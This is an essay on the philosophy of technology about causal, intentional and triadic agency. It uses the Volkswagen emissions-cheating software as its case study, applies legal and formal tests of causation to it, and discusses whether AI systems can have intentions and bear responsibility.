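# Causal, intentional and triadic agency: assigning responsibility for harms caused by technology

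## Agency, responsibility and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

Causal, intentional and triadic agency are concepts in the philosophy of technology. They are used to describe how people and artifacts (things people make, including software and AI systems) bring about an outcome together, and to work out who is responsible for that outcome when it is harmful. In *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, two scholars of technology and society, adopted causal and intentional agency from earlier philosophy and added triadic agency, which a user, a designer and an artifact exercise together. Their subject was artificial intelligence, but they based their argument on the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which did not require AI.

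From model year 2009 onward, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. The cars could not have passed without the software, which ran with nobody from Volkswagen in the car. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the question of who or what committed the wrong has a different answer from the question of who deserves the blame. They say any full account of what brought the fraud about must include the software, even though nobody can sensibly blame it.

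### Action, behavior and responsibility

Philosophers traditionally define agency as the capacity to act, and they separate action from mere behavior. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate the difference with two ways of learning that it is time to go, from a person or from an alarm clock. You may leave at the same moment in either case, but the explanations are of different kinds. A mental state explains the person's remark, because she remembered the time and meant you to know it. The clock rings only because material causes drive its mechanism. On the traditional view, only the person acted.

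That usage is no longer universal. Computer scientists speak of "artificial agents" and count the operations of a program or a robot as actions. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose encyclopedia entry on agency Johnson and Verdicchio quote, allows both usages by giving the word a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, there is agency wherever things causally affect one another, so the alarm clock is an agent, and so is the rain that wears away a roof. In the narrow sense, which Schlosser regards as the usual one, agency is the performance of intentional actions. Both senses are legitimate, but an argument goes wrong if it starts with one and finishes with the other. Johnson and Verdicchio think that much speculation about future AI makes this mistake by moving from programs that have effects to programs that have drives and interests of their own.

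"Responsibility" is just as ambiguous. Anything that helps bring about an event is causally responsible for it. Moral responsibility is more demanding, since it makes someone an appropriate target of praise or blame, or of a demand to answer for what happened. Legal responsibility is liability under a legal system's rules, which do not always match moral fault. The alarm clock is causally responsible for alerting you, but as Johnson and Verdicchio point out, no one seriously praises it for ringing or holds it liable for staying silent.

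The same distinctions apply between people. Someone who unknowingly bought a rigged Volkswagen added to the pollution with every trip, and so bore some causal responsibility for it. But nobody blames her, and US prosecutors counted such buyers among the victims of the crime.

### How the software cheated the test

The fullest account of the scheme is the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen. The statement is strong evidence because the company accepted the facts as true and promised not to contradict them in any proceeding. However, the agreement concerns only US law, leaves out some of what both sides knew, and identifies individuals by letter instead of by name.

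The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants to protect human health and the environment. Carmakers had to comply fully with much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides by model year 2007. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in America and was developing a new 2-liter engine to do so. The supervisors realized they could not design one that would both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers. Employees working under them instead wrote software to get around the limits.

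They could do this because the test was predictable. US regulators measure emissions on a dynamometer, a stand on which the wheels turn while the car stays still, using drive cycles they publish in advance. The software checked whether the car was running through one of these cycles. If it was, the car ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides within the limit. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the emissions controls did much less, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Johnson and Verdicchio describe the emissions equipment as catalytic converters and valves, and suggest that Volkswagen turned it down on the road to save fuel or improve performance.

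Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed the larger 3-liter engines. Cars with these engines inject a solution of urea and water into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. According to the US Department of Justice, Audi's engineers set the software to inject less of it in ordinary driving so that the cars could use a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and go longer between services.

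Software may legally sense how a car is running and adjust its emissions controls, but the manufacturer has to describe each such function to the regulators and justify it. A function becomes a "defeat device" when it weakens the controls in normal use without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen's software was unlawful because it weakened the controls on the road without any such reason.

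The software itself may have contributed an effect that nobody at Volkswagen had wanted. In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it was designed to take. They responded by refining the cheating software so that cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and later into older ones during maintenance, and employees told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

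### Discovery and damage

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured what three cars emitted on the road. The two with the rigged 2-liter engine emitted nitrogen oxides at up to about 40 times the legal limit. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then spent more than a year asking the company increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the cause, and their staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

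The concealment ended on August 19, 2015, when a Volkswagen employee, against his superiors' instructions, told the California regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA made its finding public on September 18. The company still publicly denied on November 2 that its 3-liter engines had any forbidden software, but Audi admitted to the EPA later that month that they did. The scheme put about 585,000 cars on American roads, according to the US Department of Justice. It affected several million worldwide.

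The criminal cases expressed the damage in money. US prosecutors calculated a financial loss of about $8.5 billion, after halving the figure to allow for the risks of a trial, and Volkswagen separately agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating buyers and a fund to remedy nitrogen oxide pollution. A German court later put the damage in its case at about €2.1 billion, which Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) describes as damage to drivers. None of these figures is an estimate of illness or early death. Johnson and Verdicchio treat the case as one of software harming humans, which is reasonable since emissions limits exist to protect health, but the courts dealt mainly with deception.

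### Who decided

Johnson and Verdicchio submitted their paper in July 2017 and took their account of events inside Volkswagen from a 2016 *Fortune* article. According to top management, the engineers chose the defeat device on their own. Management said the engineers had realized that the engine would never meet the US standard without a large investment, did not want to bring their superiors bad news, and so added the software instead of changing the engine. In this version, the engineers meant to break the law and top management perhaps did not.

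The paper presents this only as an allegation. It does not excuse management even if the story is true, because management deliberately set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. This point is sensible and does not depend on who first thought of the software.

A more detailed record was already available, however, in the statement of facts published with the January 2017 plea agreement, which Volkswagen noted in its annual report for 2016. According to that statement, the engineers did not act alone. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's version of the software was pure cheating and that they absolutely could not use it in its existing form for the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November he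 heard what the software was for, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor let the project continue after a contentious meeting in October 2007, knowing that the cars could not pass emissions tests without the device.

The pattern recurred with the steering-wheel function. In July 2012, engineers used a document to explain the suspected cause of the failures to two supervisors, and each told them to destroy the document. Some employees again raised concerns about extending the device and asked their superiors to decide. The supervisor of engine development for the whole company authorized the extension in April 2013.

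This is hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers hid bad news from everyone above them, since several of them reported it. But it does not show that top management was lying, because the US Department of Justice uses "supervisors" to mean senior employees below the company's management board. The statement of facts places the decision well up the hierarchy, but not at the top.

Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty on March 10, 2017, to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*). It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The department also announced indictments of six executives and employees (*Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

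Volkswagen, a company and not a human being, pleaded guilty, but its guilt rested on what particular people knew and did. Under US law a company acts through its employees, and in the plea agreement Volkswagen accepted responsibility for what its employees had done in the course of their jobs. This partly answers the objection that a guilty company is a counterexample to the view that only humans bear responsibility.

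### The German trials

On May 26, 2025, after a trial that lasted nearly four years and included 175 days of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received the heaviest sentence, four and a half years in prison. The judges placed him at the center of events and gave him a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. A former department head received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months, and the Volkswagen brand's former board member for development, the most senior of the four, received a suspended sentence of 15 months.

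*Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (dpa-AFX, 2025) reports that the court held each of the four defendants guilty of fraud from the time he knew about the cheating software, and did not hold them all equally responsible for the damage. The software had the same effects before and after a manager found out about it, so his guilt depended on his state of mind. Rank did not determine how responsible each man was either, since the most senior defendant received the shortest sentence.

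The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, also said that the four were not solely responsible. Many people had developed the engines, dividing the work within a very hierarchical system, and some who had played key roles were not facing charges. He complained that witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence, partly because they had been involved themselves. Such evidence makes it harder in practice to apply any account that ties responsibility to states of mind. Investigators can read the code and measure the exhaust, but they depend heavily on emails and on testimony from the people with the most to lose to establish what people knew and intended.

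The convictions are not final, as the four men regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, no decision was in sight in early November 2026. A fourth trial was due to open in Braunschweig that month against three more former managers. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to develop the defeat device or of failing to intervene to stop its further development, so doing nothing may also turn out to be criminal. Eight others accused in the same case avoided trial by making payments. A fifth trial, with six defendants, followed on November 24, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). The court has scheduled hearings in both trials until the end of 2028.

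Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive who resigned within days of the scandal breaking, was due to be tried with the first defendants, but the court severed his case for health reasons before that trial opened in September 2021. He later faced a separate trial on charges of fraud, market manipulation and false testimony to a parliamentary committee (Business Day, *Fraud trial of former VW chief Winterkorn suspended due to poor health*, 2024). An accident and a hospital stay interrupted it. On July 1, 2025, the court "provisionally terminated" the proceedings but left open a return to trial if his health allowed (The Week, *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*, 2025). He was still unfit in November 2026. Winterkorn denies any criminal responsibility, and because his case has not reached a verdict, the question that Johnson and Verdicchio left open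 in 2017 remains open for him.

### Shared agency, human responsibility

The software was evidence in all these proceedings, but never a defendant. Johnson and Verdicchio knew of no one who had suggested that the defeat device was responsible for the fraud, although the fraud depended on it. They distinguish three kinds of agency in order to show why it is right not to hold the software responsible, while still recognizing that it played a part.

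Causal agency is the power to affect what happens, and both people and artifacts have it. Intentional agency is the capacity to act on intentions, which Johnson and Verdicchio attribute only to humans. Triadic agency is the joint agency of a user who wants a goal achieved, a designer who takes on the task, and the artifact the designer creates to achieve it. In the Volkswagen case, Johnson and Verdicchio treat top management as the user and the engineers as the designers. They count the managers, the engineers and the defeat device as parts of the agency that produced the fraud, but they hold only the managers and engineers responsible. In their view, how much responsibility each bears depends on what they intended, knew or failed to consider.

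## Causal agency: what people and artifacts each contribute to a harm

A thing has causal agency if it has causal efficacy, the power to make a difference to what happens, even if it has no mind or purpose. The defeat device had causal agency because it controlled the engines in a way that made the cars seem to pass the emissions test. The managers and engineers had it too, although in their case the chain of causes began with intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that ecosystems, and even ideas such as fairness, shape events, but they consider only humans and artifacts.

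They call artifacts agents because they think people have paid too little attention to how technology shapes social arrangements, institutions and values, and they want to correct this. Public argument about the Volkswagen case, for example, was mostly about who had known and who had decided. Those are the right questions for a court, but to explain how a decision made in 2006 could raise the emissions of an American car years later, one also has to describe the software.

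### Actor-network theory

Johnson and Verdicchio compare their broad sense of agency with actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded in the 1980s. Its followers use "actant" for anything, human or not, that contributes to a state of affairs. The sociologist Edwin Sayes, in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology*, quotes Latour's test, by which a thing is an actor if it makes a difference to what some other agent does and there is a trial by which someone could detect that difference. Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, called Sayes's review "very balanced".

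The defeat device easily meets the criterion for causal agency. Because of it, regulators approved cars they would otherwise have rejected, and an engineer could show the difference by repeating the emissions test on the same car with the device switched off.

A town can slow drivers down with a police officer, a sign or a speed bump, and Latour regards all three as enforcing the same rule, as the philosopher Philip Brey explains in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014). Another of Latour's examples is a hotel that gets its keys back by attaching them to something so awkward to carry that guests gladly leave them at the desk. Latour concludes that sociologists should describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms, a principle he calls symmetry. He also thinks that humans do not act alone. When a driver fastens a seat belt, the warning light, the engineers who designed it and the police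 all help to bring that about, and calling it the driver's action only puts the focus on the driver.

Latour applies the same reasoning to responsibility. Asked whether the person or the gun is responsible for a killing, he answered that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", according to Fritz, Brandt and colleagues in *Moral agency without responsibility?* Johnson and Verdicchio accept that the gun contributes to the killing, but not that it bears any responsibility. Whether their position holds depends on what people and artifacts share when they cause something together, and "making a difference" is too loose to settle that. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed more precise tests.

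### Three tests of causation

The most familiar test of causation is the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* describes this test as the most widely used criterion of causal contribution. The idea is older than its legal use, and philosophers have defined causes this way since Hume. In negligence cases, according to the legal scholar Robertson (2009), a court imagines the defendant behaving just well enough not to be negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

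The but-for test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) gives the example of two snipers whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. If either sniper had not fired, the victim would still have died, so under the test neither shot caused the death.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* notes that he was building on the work of H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and of J.L. Mackie. To apply the test, one finds a set of conditions that all actually occurred and that together were enough to produce the harm, then removes the suspected cause. If the remaining conditions would no longer be enough, the removed condition was a cause. The first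 sniper's shot passes because it was enough to kill in the circumstances, and removing it from the set that contains only that shot leaves the set empty. The second shot passes for the same reason. Under this test, a cause must be necessary to some sufficient set, but it need not be necessary to the outcome itself.

Wright's proposal has been influential. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called it the most successful recent work in its area. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, still defend it against the but-for test, which they say dominates philosophy, law and economics.

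Both tests give a yes or a no. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern wanted a number, because some causes seem to matter more than others. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have changed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, none of them could, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. If the smallest such number is *k*, the factor's "degree of responsibility" is

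1/(*k* + 1).

In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0, and each vote for Mr. B scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

The name is unfortunate, because Chockler and Halpern's definitions measure how critical a factor was. They point out that the definitions deliberately ignore intentions and the alternatives open to the person, both of which they think moral judgment requires.

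### Scoring the Volkswagen fraud

The outcome to explain is that rigged cars passed the test and went on sale. Suppose, as Johnson and Verdicchio do, that three things were essential to it: management set the goal and held to it, the engineers wrote the code, and the software ran in the cars. Let *M*, *E* and *S* each equal 1 if the corresponding thing happened and 0 if it did not. Then the fraud *F* is

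*F* = min(*M*, *E*, *S*),

so that *F* equals 1 only if all three do.

The fraud depended on the goal, the code and the software installed in the car. The engineers would have had no reason to cheat without the goal, and nothing to install without the code. Without the software in the car, the engine would have run in one mode everywhere, and would either have failed the test or been clean on the road. Each is therefore a but-for cause. Each is also a NESS cause, because the three together were enough for the fraud and any two were not. Nothing else has to change for the outcome to depend on each of them, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

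Now suppose the engineers had installed two independent cheating routines, either of which could fool the test alone. The equation becomes

*F* = min(*M*, *E*, max(*S*₁, *S*₂)).

If either routine is deleted, the other still does the job, so neither is a but-for cause. By that test, the fraud depended on software but no piece of software caused it. Under Wright's test both routines are causes, because the goal, the code and either routine form a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without that routine. On Chockler and Halpern's measure each routine scores 1/2, since one change (switching the other off) makes it decisive. Management and the engineers still score 1.

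This does not mean that people matter more than devices, because the scores can also be reversed. Suppose there is one routine and two supervisors both approve it, when either approval would have been enough. Each supervisor then scores 1/2 and the software scores 1.

| Case | Factor | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One routine | Management's goal | Yes | Yes | 1 |
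| | Engineers' code-writing | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| | Software | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Two routines, either sufficient | Management's goal | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| | Engineers' code-writing | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| | Each routine | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Two approvals, either sufficient | Each supervisor's approval | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| | Engineers' code-writing | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| | Software | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Backups are harder for the NESS test to handle. Suppose the second routine would have run only if the first had failed, and it never ran. Intuitively, it caused nothing, yet the goal, the code and an installed backup seem to form a sufficient set, which would make the idle backup a NESS cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, presses this objection with an example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright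 answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning the tea and drinking it are sufficient for death without that extra condition, because Pamela dies either way. He thinks the NESS test lacks a proper definition of "sufficient". Beckers defines the term using causal models and finds that the test still gives the wrong result in some cases, including one in which it counts a sniper's failure to shoot as a cause of the death.

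Chockler and Halpern avoid the problem by modeling the steps in between, such as whether a routine was merely installed or actually ran. An idle backup then scores 0. The routine that ran scores 1 if we can assume that the backup would have stayed off even if that routine had not run. If we instead assume that the backup would have worked as designed, we have to suppose that it was absent, and this one change lowers the score to 1/2.

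An engineer who wrote the code might excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have written it if he had refused. Even if that is true, he is still a cause, and with one colleague willing to replace him, the same calculation gives him a score of at least 1/2.

These results depend on the model as much as on the formula. Halpern says that there may be no single right model, and regards this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. He also calls the 1/(*k* + 1) formula "admittedly a naive definition". One weakness is that it considers only the smallest number of changes that would make a factor decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which the outcome can be traced either to players 1 and 3 or to players 2 and 3. All three score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both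 pairs.

The paper's alternative is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. If the factors are added one at a time, each factor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which adding it completes the fraud. With two redundant routines there are 24 orders. Management completes the fraud in 10 of them, the engineers in 10, and each routine in 2, giving shares of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The ratio between people and devices is now five to one instead of two to one. In the case of the two supervisors, however, the same method gives the software 5/12 and each supervisor 1/12.

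### People and devices get the same scores

No refinement of this kind will separate a person from a device, because the formulas don't depend on what sort of thing each factor is. Halpern's other main example is a forest fire with two possible sources, an arsonist and a bolt of lightning. The two score equally, at 1/2 each if either would have been enough and 1 each if the wood was so wet that the fire needed both. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes how the measure is used in formal verification, the mathematical checking of hardware and software designs. There the factors may all be parts of a system, and a score of 1 means the system has no backup for that part.

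Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" also accounts for what a person believed. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility he would have in each situation he considered possible, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that man's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. But if each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may prefer to use the beliefs a person should have had, as with a doctor who never checked whether a drug was dangerous for his patient.

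This distinguishes the Volkswagen engineers from their software, which had no beliefs to average over, but it may not distinguish people from every artifact. Beckers's definition of responsibility has a causal and an epistemic condition. He designed it to apply to AI systems, and he represents an agent's beliefs simply as a set of probabilities. A program can store probabilities, but causal analysis cannot show whether they amount to beliefs, because that is a question about minds.

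The scores also do not explain why Johnson and Verdicchio single out users, designers and artifacts as "the most powerful agents in this kind of event". If US regulators had kept their drive cycles secret, the software could not have recognized the test, so by the same reasoning the decision to publish them scores 1. Customers' willingness to buy the cars also scores 1. A version of Halpern's theory excludes such factors by treating them as normal background, like the oxygen in a forest fire. But he notes that what we consider normal depends on moral judgments and conventions as well as frequency. We count publishing a test procedure as normal, and cheating on it as abnormal, partly for moral reasons. Johnson and Verdicchio say openly that they chose the roles of user and designer in order to deal with responsibility, so their choice, though reasonable, is not a finding about causal power.

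The arithmetic does help with Latour's claim that responsibility must be shared. "Sharing" can mean dividing something up, so that more for one party leaves less for the others. Shapley values work like this because they always add up to 1. If we count only management and the engineers, each gets 1/2, and if we add the software, each of the three gets 1/3. On this view, listing more equipment could reduce the managers' portion. But "sharing" can also mean that several parties each contributed something essential, and Chockler and Halpern's scores work this way. In the simple Volkswagen case they add up to 3, and including the software doesn't lower anyone else's score.

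I think the second sense fits Johnson and Verdicchio's position and explains why it is stable, since they can insist that the software was essential without reducing what the managers and engineers have to answer for. The law already separates causation from responsibility in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, human behavior, animal behavior and natural events can all be relevant causes, but only human beings and legal persons such as corporations and states can bear legal responsibility.

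### Is "agency" the right word?

Fritz and colleagues find Johnson's theory consistent and almost accurate, but they consider it misleading to use "agency" for merely being a cause, because the word then covers human beings, computer systems and the interaction between them. They would prefer "factor", "cause" or "actor", though "actor" seems no improvement. They fear that the wider use of "agent" will make it harder to ask who is responsible.

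Brey agrees with his opponents that we should judge a concept by its usefulness, including what it brings to our attention and what it hides. He argues that calling artifacts moral agents draws attention to their influence on what people do, but hides the difference between acting for a reason and causing something. A speed bump causes cars to slow down, but only the planners intended that result. Calling the bump a moral agent also hides a difference in what we can do about the behavior. We can argue with a police officer, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

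As an alternative, Brey proposes structural ethics, the study of how whole arrangements of people and things produce good or bad results. He calls anything in the arrangement that helps to determine such a result a "moral factor". A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a moral principle and negative if it helps to violate one. It is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. Factors can influence outcomes directly or through people's behavior. Brey intends structural ethics to supplement the ordinary ethics of individuals, which still deals with deliberation and blame.

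In Brey's scheme, the defeat device was an intentional negative factor in the pollution, which it caused directly, and in the regulators' decision to approve the cars, which it influenced by misleading them. If the engineers were right that cars stuck in test mode were wearing out their exhaust systems, the device was an accidental factor in those failures. Brey's terms therefore show whether anyone wanted the effect, which the phrase "causal agency" alone does not.

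Part of Brey's criticism does not apply to Johnson and Verdicchio's 2018 paper, however. He was writing about earlier work, including a 2004 paper by Johnson and Thomas Powers, which held that artifacts have intentional states and can be moral agents. The 2018 paper makes neither claim, and Brey agrees with it that only humans bear responsibility when an artifact is involved.

The remaining disagreement is almost entirely about vocabulary. Johnson and Verdicchio could replace "causal agent" with "causal factor" throughout their argument and still reach all their conclusions: the software was essential, it cannot be blamed, and the inquiry has to turn to the people who wanted it and built it. They keep the word "agent" because, they say, it makes readers take artifacts seriously as part of the human world. Powers and Johnson had likewise spoken of "practical reasons" for it. This is a claim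 about how a word affects readers, and they offer no evidence for it. Fritz and colleagues also offer no evidence for the opposite worry, though psychologists have since run experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines.

I think "factor" is the safer word. Using the same noun for having effects and for having intentions makes it easier to confuse the two, a mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio criticize in writing about AI. The risk is negligible with a speed bump, which nobody is tempted to blame, but greater with a system that can explain its choices in fluent sentences. Brey was willing to call some future machines "quasi-moral agents" if they could deliberate about right and wrong, though he doubted that they would have the free will or the feelings that full moral agency requires.

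## Intentional agency, and whether an AI system can have it

Johnson and Verdicchio use "intentional agency" to mean the capacity to act on intentions, which begin the chain of causes. We can trace a rigged Volkswagen's pollution from the exhaust back through the software to the engineer who wrote the code. The explanation changes in kind when it reaches the engineer because, unlike with the software, we can ask what he wanted and why he thought the code would achieve it.

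Johnson and Verdicchio hold that malice and negligence both require intentional agency. If only humans have it, then only humans can be at fault for a harm, however much a machine contributed to it. Their framework therefore depends heavily on their claim that AI systems lack intentions. Johnson had defended a version of this claim twelve years earlier, on different grounds.

### The five conditions of action

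Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), took five conditions from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what makes something an action. Behavior is an action, and so open to moral evaluation, only if it meets all of them:

1. The agent has an inner state consisting of mental states such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward event, in which the agent does something or moves her body.
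3. The inner state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a "patient", a recipient who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the last four conditions. Changes inside a computer cause changes on a screen or in another machine, and these can hurt people, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. She argues that the distinction between inner and outer is no worse for computers than for us, even though a computer's "inner" states are just as physical as its outputs, because brain states are physical too. The defeat device meets the four conditions as well. Its internal state switched the engine to a dirtier mode, and the exhaust went into air that people breathe.

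According to Johnson, the first condition is the one that computers fail. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if we called some of their states mental, none would be an intending to act, because that comes from the agent's freedom. She gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun at hand. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger, but Jack does not shoot. John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom.

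If she is right, a machine could represent the facts and have goals and still lack what makes behavior an action. But the example works only if an intention is more than beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about that. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Donald Davidson, whose theory of action became the standard one, first held that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, and later that they do not. On his early view, Johnson's story is impossible, because two men with the same beliefs and desires would have the same intentions. Even on his later view, freedom is only one explanation of the difference. Jack may be slower to decide, or have a habit of leaving guns alone.

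Johnson concedes that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks that holding people accountable makes no sense without it. She considers the objection that some computers are free in a similar way, since neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot predict. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers freedom from unpredictability, but our lack of knowledge does not justify her conclusion that computer systems "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Compatibilists, who believe that people can choose freely even in a fully determined world, would also reject her assumption that freedom requires some break in the chain of causes.

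### From built-in intentionality to metaphor

Johnson denied that computers have intentions, but she did not want moral philosophers to treat them like rocks. In the 2006 paper, she says that artifacts have "intentionality", meaning that their designers made them to respond to inputs in certain ways. For example, a search engine returns results when someone types in words, as its designers intended, although they never specified each result. A stick also turns an input into an output when someone swings it, but it has no intentionality because nobody designed it.

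Johnson's main example is a landmine that explodes many years after a battle, when a child steps on it. The designer built the mine to explode under enough pressure, and the soldiers put it in that field for a purpose, so human intentions explain why it was there and why it went off, even though neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child. Johnson says the same of a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the Internet, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice. The designer and the user may not know exactly what such a program does, but in her view this means only that they are taking a risk with other people's machines.

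In 2018, Johnson and Verdicchio wrote that intentionality in artifacts is "only metaphorical", and that people who attribute intentions to artifacts are speaking as if artifacts had them. Taken literally, this contradicts the earlier paper. The two papers are consistent if the later remark concerns only intentions, which are mental states, and not the property of being poised to respond. A landmine, for example, is poised to kill whoever steps on it but has no intentions.

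The two ways of speaking still commit Johnson to different claims. In the 2006 version, an artifact's intentionality depends on its history, so if a natural object and a manufactured one were physically identical, only the manufactured one would have intentionality. This version also makes designers the source of whatever the artifact is directed at, which is harder to maintain for systems that learn. The 2018 version is simpler, since artifacts contribute causal efficacy and all the purposes belong to people. But it no longer has a term for what an artifact is for, which Brey's "intentional factor" supplies. It also commits Johnson to the sweeping claim that every description of an AI system as trying, wanting or planning is either a figure of speech or shorthand for a claim about causes.

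### The argument from computation

Johnson and Verdicchio defend that claim without mentioning freedom. They argue that AI is computational and intentions are not, so the two are "ontologically different", meaning different kinds of thing. Anyone who says that a future AI system will have intentions is assuming computationalism, the theory that something computational could be the same as a human mental state. Nobody has established that theory. Johnson and Verdicchio complain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who attribute goals of its own to future AI do not worry much about how computation could produce them.

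They concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism either, so they do not claim that technology could never produce intentions.

This concession undermines the argument. To say that "intentions are not computational" is to deny computationalism, at least about intentions, so if the truth of computationalism is an open question, the premise is too. Yet Johnson and Verdicchio rely on the premise when they imagine an advanced AI system that designs a defeat device by itself. They say the system has only causal agency because it "consists of software running on a computer", and that to think otherwise is to leap over an "ontological chasm" between computational artifacts and sentient beings.

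An open question can support the weaker position that we may withhold belief in machine intentions until someone gives a good reason to think they exist. This is a reasonable default, but it depends on the available evidence and may have to change. An open question can also support a practical rule that we should assign responsibility as if machines had no intentions until we know better. Johnson and Verdicchio have a separate reason for such a rule, since they think that responsibility exists to motivate people to behave well and should therefore fall on those who can prevent harm. That reason holds even if computationalism is true.

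Both sides bear some of the burden of proof. Anyone who predicts that future AI *will* have intentions needs to argue for this, and proving computationalism would not be enough. Computationalists need not believe that a spreadsheet intends anything just because it performs computations, so proving their theory would show only that the right program could have intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio already accept the weaker claim that AI *might* have intentions. A machine could also have intentions even if computationalism were false, provided that having them depends on how a system behaves and on how we can best explain it.

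### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took roughly that view. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) describes his three stances for predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance toward a volcano when we apply the laws of nature to it. We take the design stance toward an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at a set time because it was made to do so. We take the intentional stance toward a shopper when we predict that she will head for the avocados because she intends to make guacamole. On this view, whether something has mental states depends on how we can interpret its behavior, so "as if" talk leaves out no hidden further fact.

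Semler finds it most plausible that whether the intentional stance is justified depends on how useful it is to attribute mental states. Merely being able to take the stance is not enough, Semler argues, because then a volcano could want to spew lava. People in a 1944 experiment even took it toward simple shapes moving around a screen, describing a triangle as running away from some circles. Requiring that no other explanation be available would be too strict, because we can always explain a robot by its programming and could in principle explain a person by her neurons and upbringing.

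She also describes what the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A piano can produce harmony even though it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. Similarly, saying that an AI system is only software running on a computer does not show that it lacks intentions, unless someone explains why software cannot have them.

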